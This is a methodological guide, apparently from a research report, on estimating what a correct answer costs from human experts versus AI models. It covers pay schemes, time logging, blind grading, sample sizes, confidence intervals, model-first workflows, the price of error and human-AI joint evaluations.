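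Sources differ on what makes conditions fair. Cowley and colleagues want to remove human disadvantages unrelated to the question, such as limited memory, and human advantages such as past experience. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) often prefer conditions close to those of a potential attacker. To estimate what a buyer would pay, researchers should recreate the buyer's working conditions. A chemist who would normally look up a constant should be able to do so, and the model should have the same reference material.

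The conditions also include preparation. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing experiments, paid its 24 experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they saw the task. At $100 an hour, that would add $400 to $1,600 per expert. It then used the best of at least two human attempts as the expert baseline for each task. This helps show what a strong researcher can achieve, but measuring cost requires the result of every attempt.

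Researchers can use a pilot study to set the time limit. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which a study bases its eight-hour limit on a trial with three experts, who then do not take part in the main test. The instructions should also match the job. METR asks its baseliners to finish as quickly as possible, which suits a measurement of speed, but a hospital would not tell a pharmacist to calculate a dose as quickly as possible.

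### Pay so that guessing and quitting gain nothing

Suppose a study pays $100 per correct answer and lets people choose their items. A chemist who is stuck on an item thinks two more hours would give a 20% chance of success, for expected pay of $10 an hour. A new item offers a 70% chance of success within an hour, for expected pay of $70, so it makes sense to quit the first item, as some of METR's baseliners did under a similar scheme. If the study instead assigns a fixed list of items and pays by the hour, the chemist loses no money by continuing.

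Payment per task creates a different problem, because careful work earns less per hour unless payment also depends on correctness. *ABC-Bench* paid $200 for each finished task, with a five-hour limit, so someone who finished in one hour earned $200 an hour, while someone who needed all five earned $40. The buyer's price is easy to calculate, but slow workers may not accept it again.

Hourly pay rewards slow work, though a time limit, a log of idle periods and a comparison with pilot times all help to counter this. A small bonus can also reward correct answers without encouraging blind guesses. On a question with four options, a study could pay $8 for a correct answer, $2 for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. A blind guess then earns $2 on average, the same as "I don't know". Someone who can rule out two options earns $4 on average by guessing, so they still have a reason to answer.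 When the study compares people with a model that always answers, it should count "I don't know" as a failure.

An $8 bonus adds $8 to the cost of each correct answer, and the payments for "I don't know" add a little more. If a buyer would have to offer the same bonus to get the same effort, it belongs in the cost. Otherwise, researchers can report the cost with and without it.

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI, sorts pay schemes into those based on performance, completion and luck. Performance pay was the most common and was usually based on accuracy. One study paid a bonus of £0.50 per correct answer.

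It is less clear how much pay changes the scores. Declerck and colleagues suspect that a rate of $3.60 an hour partly explains why people trailed AI systems on one SuperGLUE task, and they recommend higher pay and better training. But that comparison didn't vary pay alone. A pilot could do this by offering a larger bonus to a random half of the participants. If they score much higher, the original pay was too low to show what people can do.

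### Log every hour

The log should have one row per attempt, with the person, the item, the answer, the working time, the result and the reason the attempt ended. Time spent reading instructions and the cost of review go in separate columns, so a buyer with different overheads can recalculate the price.

Working time and elapsed time can differ greatly when software does part of the job. METR (2026) found that some software developers struggled to report their time for this reason. Suppose an engineer spends 20 minutes instructing an AI agent, waits two hours for it to finish and spends 15 minutes checking the result. At $100 an hour, the labour costs $58.33 if the engineer does other paid work during the wait, and $258.33 if the employer also pays for the wait. The log should therefore record both times and what the person did while waiting.

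### Grade blind, and set the rules first

Graders should receive human and AI answers in random order and in the same format. Researchers can test whether this hides the source by asking graders to guess it for each answer. If half of 100 answers come from people, a grader guessing at random would get more than 60 right less than 2% of the time, so a score above 60 suggests that the grader can recognise the source from the style. Graders should also mark some answers twice without knowing it, and a second grader should mark a random sample.

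When a program grades answers, McCaslin and colleagues ask whether anyone compared it with human graders. Declerck and colleagues recommend adding human judgements to automatic scores, because many language skills are hard to score automatically. But a program alone can grade a dose in millilitres if it accepts every reasonable way of writing the number.

Excluding attempts can change the success rate by more than the margin of error. Suppose experts succeed on 325 of 500 attempts, or 65%. If the researchers then remove 40 wrong answers that took less than two minutes because they don't consider them serious attempts, the success rate rises to 70.7%. Those attempts should stay in the data if a buyer would have had to pay for them. If the study has an attention check that people can fail without getting the main items wrong, removing everyone who fails it may be reasonable. In either case,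 researchers have to choose the rule before they see how it affects the score.

The registered plan should list the main outcome, the exclusions, the treatment of people who give up, the weights for hard items, the procedure for correcting the answer key and the number of attempts. Researchers can change the plan later if they disclose the change. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state what evidence would have changed their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. When Reed and colleagues applied this standard to reports on three leading models from spring 2025, they found that none specified concretely what would have falsified its conclusions.

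### How many people and items to include

McCaslin and colleagues cite *Position* for the advice to choose the sample size by calculation. Suppose a study uses 100 items with five attempts each, and every attempt takes 35 minutes at $100 an hour. Pay alone comes to about $29,200. If experts succeed 65% of the time and all 500 attempts are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) = 4.2 percentage points

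But five attempts at one item are not independent, because some items are harder than others. If the results of two attempts at the same item correlate at 0.4, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.4 = 2.6. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of 2.6, to 6.7 points. The 500 attempts give about as much information as 192 independent ones.

This calculation treats the 100 items as a sample from a larger pool. If they are the whole benchmark and the claim concerns only those items, the margin falls to 3.2 points, because the choice of items no longer adds uncertainty.

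People also differ. Suppose 25 experts attempt 20 items each, and two attempts by the same person correlate at 0.1. The factor becomes 1 + (4 × 0.4) + (19 × 0.1) = 4.5, and the margin is 8.9 points. The table shows other ways to divide the 500 attempts, assuming the items are a sample from a larger pool.

| Items | Attempts per item | People | Items per person | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
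| 100 | 5 | 10 | 50 | ±11.4 points |
| 100 | 5 | 25 | 20 | ±8.9 points |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 10 | ±7.8 points |
| 250 | 2 | 50 | 10 | ±6.3 points |

The pay for attempts is the same in all four designs, but recruiting and screening 50 people costs more than recruiting and screening ten. The correlations of 0.4 and 0.1 are guesses, so a pilot should check them. For estimating the overall success rate, adding people and items is better than adding attempts per item.

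Repeated attempts help show how much difficulty varies between items, which affects the average cost. But five attempts are too few to estimate the success rate on any single item precisely. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. At $58.33 per attempt, a correct answer to that item could cost anywhere from $62 to nearly $400. Even five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 52%.

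### Put an interval on C/R

In the example, total pay of $29,167 for 325 correct answers comes to $89.74 each. Bootstrapping estimates how much this figure might vary with different people and items.

1. Draw 25 people at random from the 25 in the study, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Draw 100 items from the 100 in the same way.
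3. Count each attempt as many times as its person and its item came up together. If the person came up twice and the item three times, the attempt counts six times. If either never came up, it doesn't count.
4. Divide the total cost of the counted attempts by the number of counted successes.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% form the interval.

Resampling must keep each attempt's cost and result paired, because failed attempts may take longer than successful ones. Resampling the 500 attempts individually would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. Resampling people and items together would make it about 20% too wide on average, given the correlations above, but an interval that is too wide is usually safer than one that is too narrow.

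If every attempt costs the same, the margin of 8.9 points corresponds to an interval of about $79 to $104. The interval extends further above $89.74 than below it because a fall in the success rate changes the cost more than an equal rise does.

This total-cost figure is still a lower limit on the average cost per item if some items are harder than others. Averaging each item's C/R does not solve the problem. In the earlier example, where experts always solve half of the items and solve the rest 30% of the time, about eight of 100 items will probably have no successes in five attempts. The calculated average would then be infinite, although the true average is $126.39.

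It is better to group items by difficulty before the study, for example by how many models solve them, and to calculate C/R within each group. If experts succeed in 40% of their attempts at 30 hard items, a correct answer in that group costs $145.83, with an interval of about $111 to $213 even before allowing for differences between people. If the items within a group still vary in difficulty, C/R is still a lower limit, but the error should be smaller than without grouping.

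### What to publish

Existing checklists cover some of what a reader needs to judge a cost estimate. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) examined the checklists of two major AI conferences, ACL and NeurIPS. Both include items for reporting the instructions and pay that participants received, but 14 of the review's 22 concerns about evaluation had no targeted item in either checklist.

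Among the more detailed recommendations, *Position* covers how to design, run and report a human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues cover only reporting, so a weak study could meet their standard by describing its weaknesses fully. They set a minimum for each item and a higher level for full credit. Declerck and colleagues put more emphasis on who the participants were and on letting others reanalyse their answers.

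| Information | McCaslin and colleagues | Declerck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people and their expertise | Minimum | Yes |
| How the study recruited them | Full credit | Yes |
| Hourly pay | Only as part of how the study motivated people | Yes |
| Time limit and available tools | Minimum | Not listed |
| Time spent on a typical question | Full credit | Not listed |
| Margin of error | Full credit | Not listed |
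| Every person's answers | Not listed | Yes |
| Hours spent on failed attempts | Not listed | Not listed |

A study could follow both sets of recommendations and still leave readers unable to calculate the cost of a correct answer, because neither set includes reporting the time spent on failed attempts. Publishing the log, with names removed, would fill this gap. Readers could then apply different wage rates, exclude different attempts or calculate a confidence interval for a part of the benchmark that the researchers did not analyse.

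McCaslin and colleagues also allow for tests without a human baseline, but they ask for the reason and for another way to interpret the model's score, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. If specialists are too scarce to test, this is more honest than reporting an assumed human score of 100%.

### When experts normally work with AI

As of 2026, many experts use AI for the work that a study would ask them to do unaided. METR encountered this problem when it repeated an earlier experiment on how much AI speeds up open-source software developers. In the new study, 57 developers proposed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

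Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others submitted such tasks but were less likely to complete them when they could not use AI, and one developer completed none of these. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the cut contributed to the problem, but attributes most of the change to higher expectations of AI.

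The missing tasks make unaided work look cheaper than it is. Suppose eight tasks take 2 hours each by hand and two take 20 hours each. The average is 5.6 hours, but if developers hold back the two long ones, it falls to 2 hours. METR considers its new results only very weak evidence of how much AI speeds up these developers. Assigning a fixed list of tasks would stop people from choosing the convenient ones, but they could still decline to take part or give up. The study should report how many people declined and how many attempts ended early, both with and without AI.

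People who have become used to AI may also be slower without it than they were a few years ago. If they now take 25% longer, a task that takes 8 hours without AI today would have taken 6.4 hours before. Adding newly timed tasks to an older benchmark would then make the new tasks look harder than they are, and a model that completes them look more capable. METR's survey shows that developers are reluctant to work without AI, but not that they have become slower without it. Researchers could test this by timing new participants on old tasks without AI and comparing the results with the original times, although the two groups would need similar skills.

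AI use can also bias times downward. *WeirdML time horizons* points out that the AI tools METR allowed on its RE-Bench research tasks would make those tasks look shorter. A study therefore has to decide what AI use to allow and enforce that decision.

#### Ban AI and monitor

*ABC-Bench* told its biologists not to use AI. It checked their work with screenshots from Upwork and compared their submissions with answers from AI models. The comparison can catch copied text or code, but it is much less useful for multiple-choice questions, where correct answers from people and models look the same. Screenshots of one computer also can't show whether someone used AI on a phone, so a supervised room is safer for short tests.

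Even a little hidden model use can change the measured cost. Suppose experts secretly use a model on a fifth of their attempts. They take 5 minutes on each of these and get 95% right, compared with 35 minutes and 65% on the rest. The study would record an average of 29 minutes and a success rate of 71%, so a correct answer would appear to cost $68 instead of $90.

If the ban on AI works, the study measures how well experts perform unaided and what their work costs. This is the right baseline for judging whether a model has reached unaided human ability. However, people may not do the job this way in 2026, and the experts who agree to take part may be those who rely on AI least.

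#### Allow AI and record its use

The second option gives the price of an answer from an expert who works as usual. The cost should include the AI bill, and the log should record which model the expert used, for how long and for which part of the task. The result goes out of date whenever the tools improve. If people copy the model's answers, the study mostly measures the model's performance, and the person's time only adds to the cost.

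A vague rule about tool use makes the result hard to interpret. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let 424 online workers use the internet and AI tools to look for information, but told them not to rely exclusively on AI and disabled copying and pasting. Without a record of what each person looked up, their average score measures neither unaided performance nor normal practice with AI.

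*TasteVal* has a clearer rule. Everyone received the same AI coding agent, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This separates the experts' scientific judgement from their ability to write code, but because they had the agent, their scores don't show what they could do alone, and their times depend on how good the agent was.

#### Test people with and without AI

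Running the study both with and without AI gives an assisted figure, an unaided figure and the difference between them. Each person could attempt ten items with AI and ten without, assigned at random, while other people attempt the same items with the conditions swapped. If each version needs 500 attempts, pay rises to about $58,300. If the attempts are independent, the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points for the success rate in each version and 5.9 for the difference between them.

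If too few people will work without AI, researchers can compare two AI systems instead. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design shows how much labour the newer model saves compared with the older one, but it can't replace an unaided baseline because it doesn't measure what an expert would achieve alone.

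## Compare a fallible expert with an AI system

Anyone who accepts that experts make mistakes has to check their answers as well as the AI's. If a check costs V and always gives the right verdict, the cost of a correct answer is

(C + V) / R

because the buyer pays for a check after every attempt, including the failed ones. At $58.33 per attempt and $10 per check, an expert who succeeds 65% of the time costs $68.33 / 0.65, or $105.12, per correct answer.

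### Try the model first

Suppose a laboratory gives every question to a model that costs $0.25 per attempt and answers 80% of the questions correctly. Someone checks each answer for $10, and the questions that the model got wrong go to an expert. The model and its check cost $10.25 per question, so the average total is

$10.25 + 0.2 × (cost of a correct answer from the expert)

| Expert's success rate | Correct expert answer to a question the model fails | Model first, then expert | Expert only |
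|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, so no check is needed | $58.33 | $21.92 | $58.33 |
| 65% on every question | $105.12 | $31.27 | $105.12 |
| 65% overall, but 30% where the model fails | $227.77 | $55.80 | about $120 |

Trying the model first is cheaper in every row, but the cost depends heavily on the expert. If a laboratory budgets $21.92 per question and the last row turns out to be true, it will run out of money after about 39% of the questions. The price of the model hardly matters, since a model that cost ten times as much would add only $2.25 per question.

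The table assumes that the model fails on the same fifth of the questions every time. If it had an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every question, the laboratory could ask again after a failure. A correct answer would then cost $10.25 / 0.8, or $12.81, and nobody would need the expert. Running the model several times on each question shows which description is closer to the truth.

### Who pays for an expensive check

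At $100 an hour, $10 buys six minutes of checking. That may be enough to check a calculation by substituting the answer back into the problem, but a GPQA question might take as long to check as to answer. V would then be $58.33, and which option is cheaper would depend on the assumption about the expert.

If the expert is always right and needs no checking, using only the expert costs $58.33 per question, while trying the model first costs $70.25. If the expert is right 65% of the time and their answers also need checking, using only the expert costs about $179, while trying the model first costs $94.48. A comparison that includes checking costs only for the AI can therefore make the expert look cheaper when trying the model first would cost less.

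### Measure the overlap item by item

The difference between $31.27 and $55.80 comes from how often experts succeed where the model fails, which can't be determined from overall scores. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 questions and an expert solves 65. The expert could have solved all 20 of the questions the model failed, which would make the average total $23.92, or none of them, which would make it infinite.

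*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap on 3,957 items, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. A plurality vote of three online raters per item was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The vote was right on 36.7% of the items the model got wrong, or 12.7% of all items. For the items the model got wrong, dividing the labour cost per item by the overall 62.5% would therefore understate the cost of a correct human answer by about 41%.

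*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that people scored 49.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%. People correctly answered about 29% of the items the model got wrong, which is only 8.9% of all items. Both studies used lay raters. According to the earlier study, the pattern could be very different with experts, especially on tasks such as GPQA Diamond.

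The comparison with experts in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) looks different. A majority vote among 48 experts was right on 37 of 89 management pitches, and a pair of specially trained models was right on 56. The experts were right on 13 of the 33 pitches that the models got wrong (39%) and on 24 of the other 56 (43%). Those 33 pitches were hardly any harder for the experts than the rest, so the experts' overall score would have been a reasonable guide to their accuracy on them. A reader could not have predicted the pattern in each of these three studies from the overall scores.

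Researchers therefore need people and models to attempt the same items, and should publish the result for each item. They also need many items that the model fails. If experts solve six of 20 such items, with one attempt at each, their true success rate could be from about 15% to 52%. In the laboratory example, the total would then be between roughly $37 and $100 per question.

The expert's success rate may also depend on whether the expert has seen the model's answer. When Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from the model, accuracy on the items the model had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, because raters did better on the items the model had got right. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause. Their raters also didn't know which answers were wrong, whereas an expert in the laboratory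 example would know that the model's answer had failed a check. Still, a laboratory that plans to show experts the rejected answer should measure their success when they can see it.

### When the check makes mistakes

A check that misses errors makes the work look cheaper. Suppose the checker in the last row of the table accepts every correct answer but also accepts one wrong answer in ten. The model gives 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the checker accepts two of them and the other 18 questions go to the expert. The checker now accepts 37% of the expert's attempts, made up of the 30% that are right and another 7% that are wrong. The average total drops from $55.80 to $43.49, but about five in every 100 accepted answers are wrong.

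Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what a wrong answer costs. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) call this the price of error, the most an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. For medical diagnosis, they multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that an error leads to a payout. They report a result of about $1,000, but the formula gives $333. Neither figure includes the harm to patients who never sue.

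At $333 per mistake, the wrong answers add about $18 per question. This raises the total to about $61, so the unreliable check costs more than the reliable one.

The price of error also makes a comparison possible when nobody can check the answers at all. The expected cost of one answer is then

C + (price of error × chance of a wrong answer)

The model's expected cost is $0.25 plus one-fifth of the cost of a mistake. A perfect expert costs $58.33, and is therefore the better choice once a mistake costs more than about $290. An expert who is right only 65% of the time is never the better choice, because they cost more than the model and make more mistakes. If a hospital wrongly assumed that its expert was perfect, it would pay more for less reliable answers whenever a mistake cost more than about $290.

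### The random guesser

Cost-of-pass can reward useless guessing, as with the coin toss in the pronoun example. Erol and colleagues showed this by having Llama-3.1-8B, a small and cheap model, pick a random option on each multiple-choice question. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a correct answer costs four times as much as a guess. On GPQA Diamond, a correct answer costs $0.00021 this way, compared with $8.07 for o1, the best of the real models.

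The guesser's figure, unlike o1's, includes no expert's fee, because a guesser has some chance of getting any question right. Under the paper's usual method of eight runs per question, a guesser would miss all eight on about 10% of the questions. Paying an expert $58.33 for each of those would bring the guesser's average to about $5.84, still less than o1's.

The guesser is cheapest when checking guesses against the answer key is free. If each check costs $10, a correct guess costs $40, compared with $12.81 for a model with an 80% chance on every attempt and $105.12 for the 65% expert. The guesser remains cheaper than that expert until a check costs about $36. This makes some sense, because someone who can reliably tell right options from wrong ones on a multiple-choice question for $10 each has little need for an expert.

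Erol and colleagues recommend four remedies, and each works only up to a point.

A guesser gives three wrong answers for every right one. With a penalty of $1 per wrong answer, a correct answer costs about $3 from the guesser and about $0.56 from the 80% model. A penalty of $0.12 is enough to make the guesser more expensive per correct answer than the model. The penalty should be based on what an error costs in the job at hand, since a figure chosen only to rule out guessing would be arbitrary.

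**Repeated success.** A question counts as solved only if the model answers it correctly several times in a row. The guesser has a 0.4% chance of four correct answers in a row, and the 80% model has a 41% chance. But guesses are so cheap that the guesser would still cost about 5 cents per solved question, compared with $2.44 for the model. The model becomes cheaper only when the test requires at least eight in a row. This remedy is also hard to apply to people, because they remember their earlier answers. Asking four different experts instead measures how often all four are right. If each is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, that would happen 18% of the time.

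The test repeats each question with the options in a different order, and the model must choose the correct answer each time. This catches a model that always picks option A, and cuts a random guesser's chance of passing to 1 in 16 with two orderings. A model that always picks the longest option can still pass, because shuffling doesn't change the wording.

Researchers can exclude strategies that nobody would use in practice, such as guessing, but they then have to decide how bad a strategy must be before they exclude it.

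### Measure people and AI together

The model-first calculation treats the model and the expert as separate workers, but many experts now use AI while they work. Erol and colleagues acknowledge leaving out such joint work, which could outperform either people or AI alone. Joint work could be added to their frontier as another strategy, with its own cost and success rate.

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue more broadly for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve tasks together. They say that testing AI alone steers developers towards replacing people, and that qualities such as helpfulness are best measured with a person present. Joint tasks can also be harder and more realistic than existing tests.

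The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes performance as a function of the computing budget and the minutes of human time. Setting human time to zero gives the AI-only score, and setting the computing budget to zero gives the human-only score. The page recommends reporting how much each extra minute of human time improves the result, which is useful for a cost comparison.

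If ten minutes of an expert's help on every question raised the unchecked model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, the help would cost $16.67 per question at $100 an hour, or about $167 for each additional correct answer. Checking the model's answers and passing its failures to an expert costs about $155 per additional correct answer if the expert solves 65% of them, but $278 if the expert solves 30%. Joint work is cheaper only in the second case, so the choice again depends on how much the expert's failures overlap with the model's.

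Combining people and AI doesn't automatically improve accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' data, someone who always knew whether to trust the person or the model would have scored 78.0%, almost 13 points more than the model alone. The researchers tried to make this choice with rules based mainly on how confident the person and the model were. Across 260 configurations, the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found a gain of 0.4 points over AI alone, too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The savings in the model-first table require a check that identifies the model's failures, and confidence scores did this poorly.

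The choice of tasks can also bias the result. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark, requires tasks that the best coding agents cannot complete alone and that are inefficient to do by hand. This makes it suitable for studying how people and AI collaborate, but a win for the team is weak evidence about ordinary programming work, because the tasks were chosen to favour teams. *CentaurBench* tests how well a model can help a weaker worker on seven work tasks, but that worker is another model, so its results provide no data on human labour costs.

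The main objection to joint tests is that they are slow and expensive. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, reply that not every new model needs one. They would screen models with ordinary benchmarks, refine them with simulated human partners, and save real participants mainly for systems close to release. They accept that simulated people probably show too little fatigue and bias. A claim about labour costs needs real participants, because simulated experts aren't paid.

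### Judge human and AI work by the same standard

Every calculation so far relies on a success rate, which automatic scoring can overstate. METR (2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to decide whether a code change fixes a real software issue. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge each one into the project.

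Even after adjusting for inconsistency among reviewers, METR found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the issue. The tests seem to make the opposite mistake, rejecting valid work, less often. Maintainers reviewed failed changes covering 27 issues and found this mistake in only one issue.

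The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The same changes score 100% on the benchmark's tests.

The standard for success affects the comparison as well as the human score. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of issues, but maintainers would merge its work on only 24%. At $1 per attempt, a successful change costs $1.67 by the tests and $4.17 by the maintainers' standard. People score 68% with the same maintainers, so comparing the model's 24% with an assumed human score of 100% would understate the model's relative performance. Its success rate is about 35% of the human rate.

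METR adjusts its main results in this way. It calculates its error bars as if the 68% were exact, but with a sample of 47 changes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. In the example, the model's relative score could then range from 30% to 44%.

The reviewers judged human and AI work alike, but the AI had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Projects had also already accepted every human change in the sample, so the 68% doesn't measure how often a developer's first attempt succeeds. METR says it is not comparing people and AI under equal conditions, and that better prompting might fix many of the AI's problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

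Rejected work can still have value. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable. A buyer might pay for a short repair instead of a new attempt, in which case a success would cost less than C/R.

Fresh expert work can also fail blind grading. In *EuroExec*, 92.4% of the experts' answers passed, so assuming that experts are always right would understate the cost of a correct answer by about 8%.

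### Questions to ask about a published claim

1. How many people attempted the items, and did any of them help to write the answer key?
2. Is the price for one attempt or for one correct answer, and does it include failed attempts by both people and AI?
3. Who checks the answers, what does a check cost, and do both sides pay for it?
4. How often did experts succeed on the items that the AI failed?
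5. Did the same graders apply the same standard to human and AI work, without knowing which was which?
6. How would a random guesser score on the same measure?
7. What does it cost when a wrong answer gets through?
8. Would the buyer otherwise hire an expert working alone, or one who also uses AI?
9. Does the conclusion still hold if the expert's success rate is 65%, or 30% on the hardest items?
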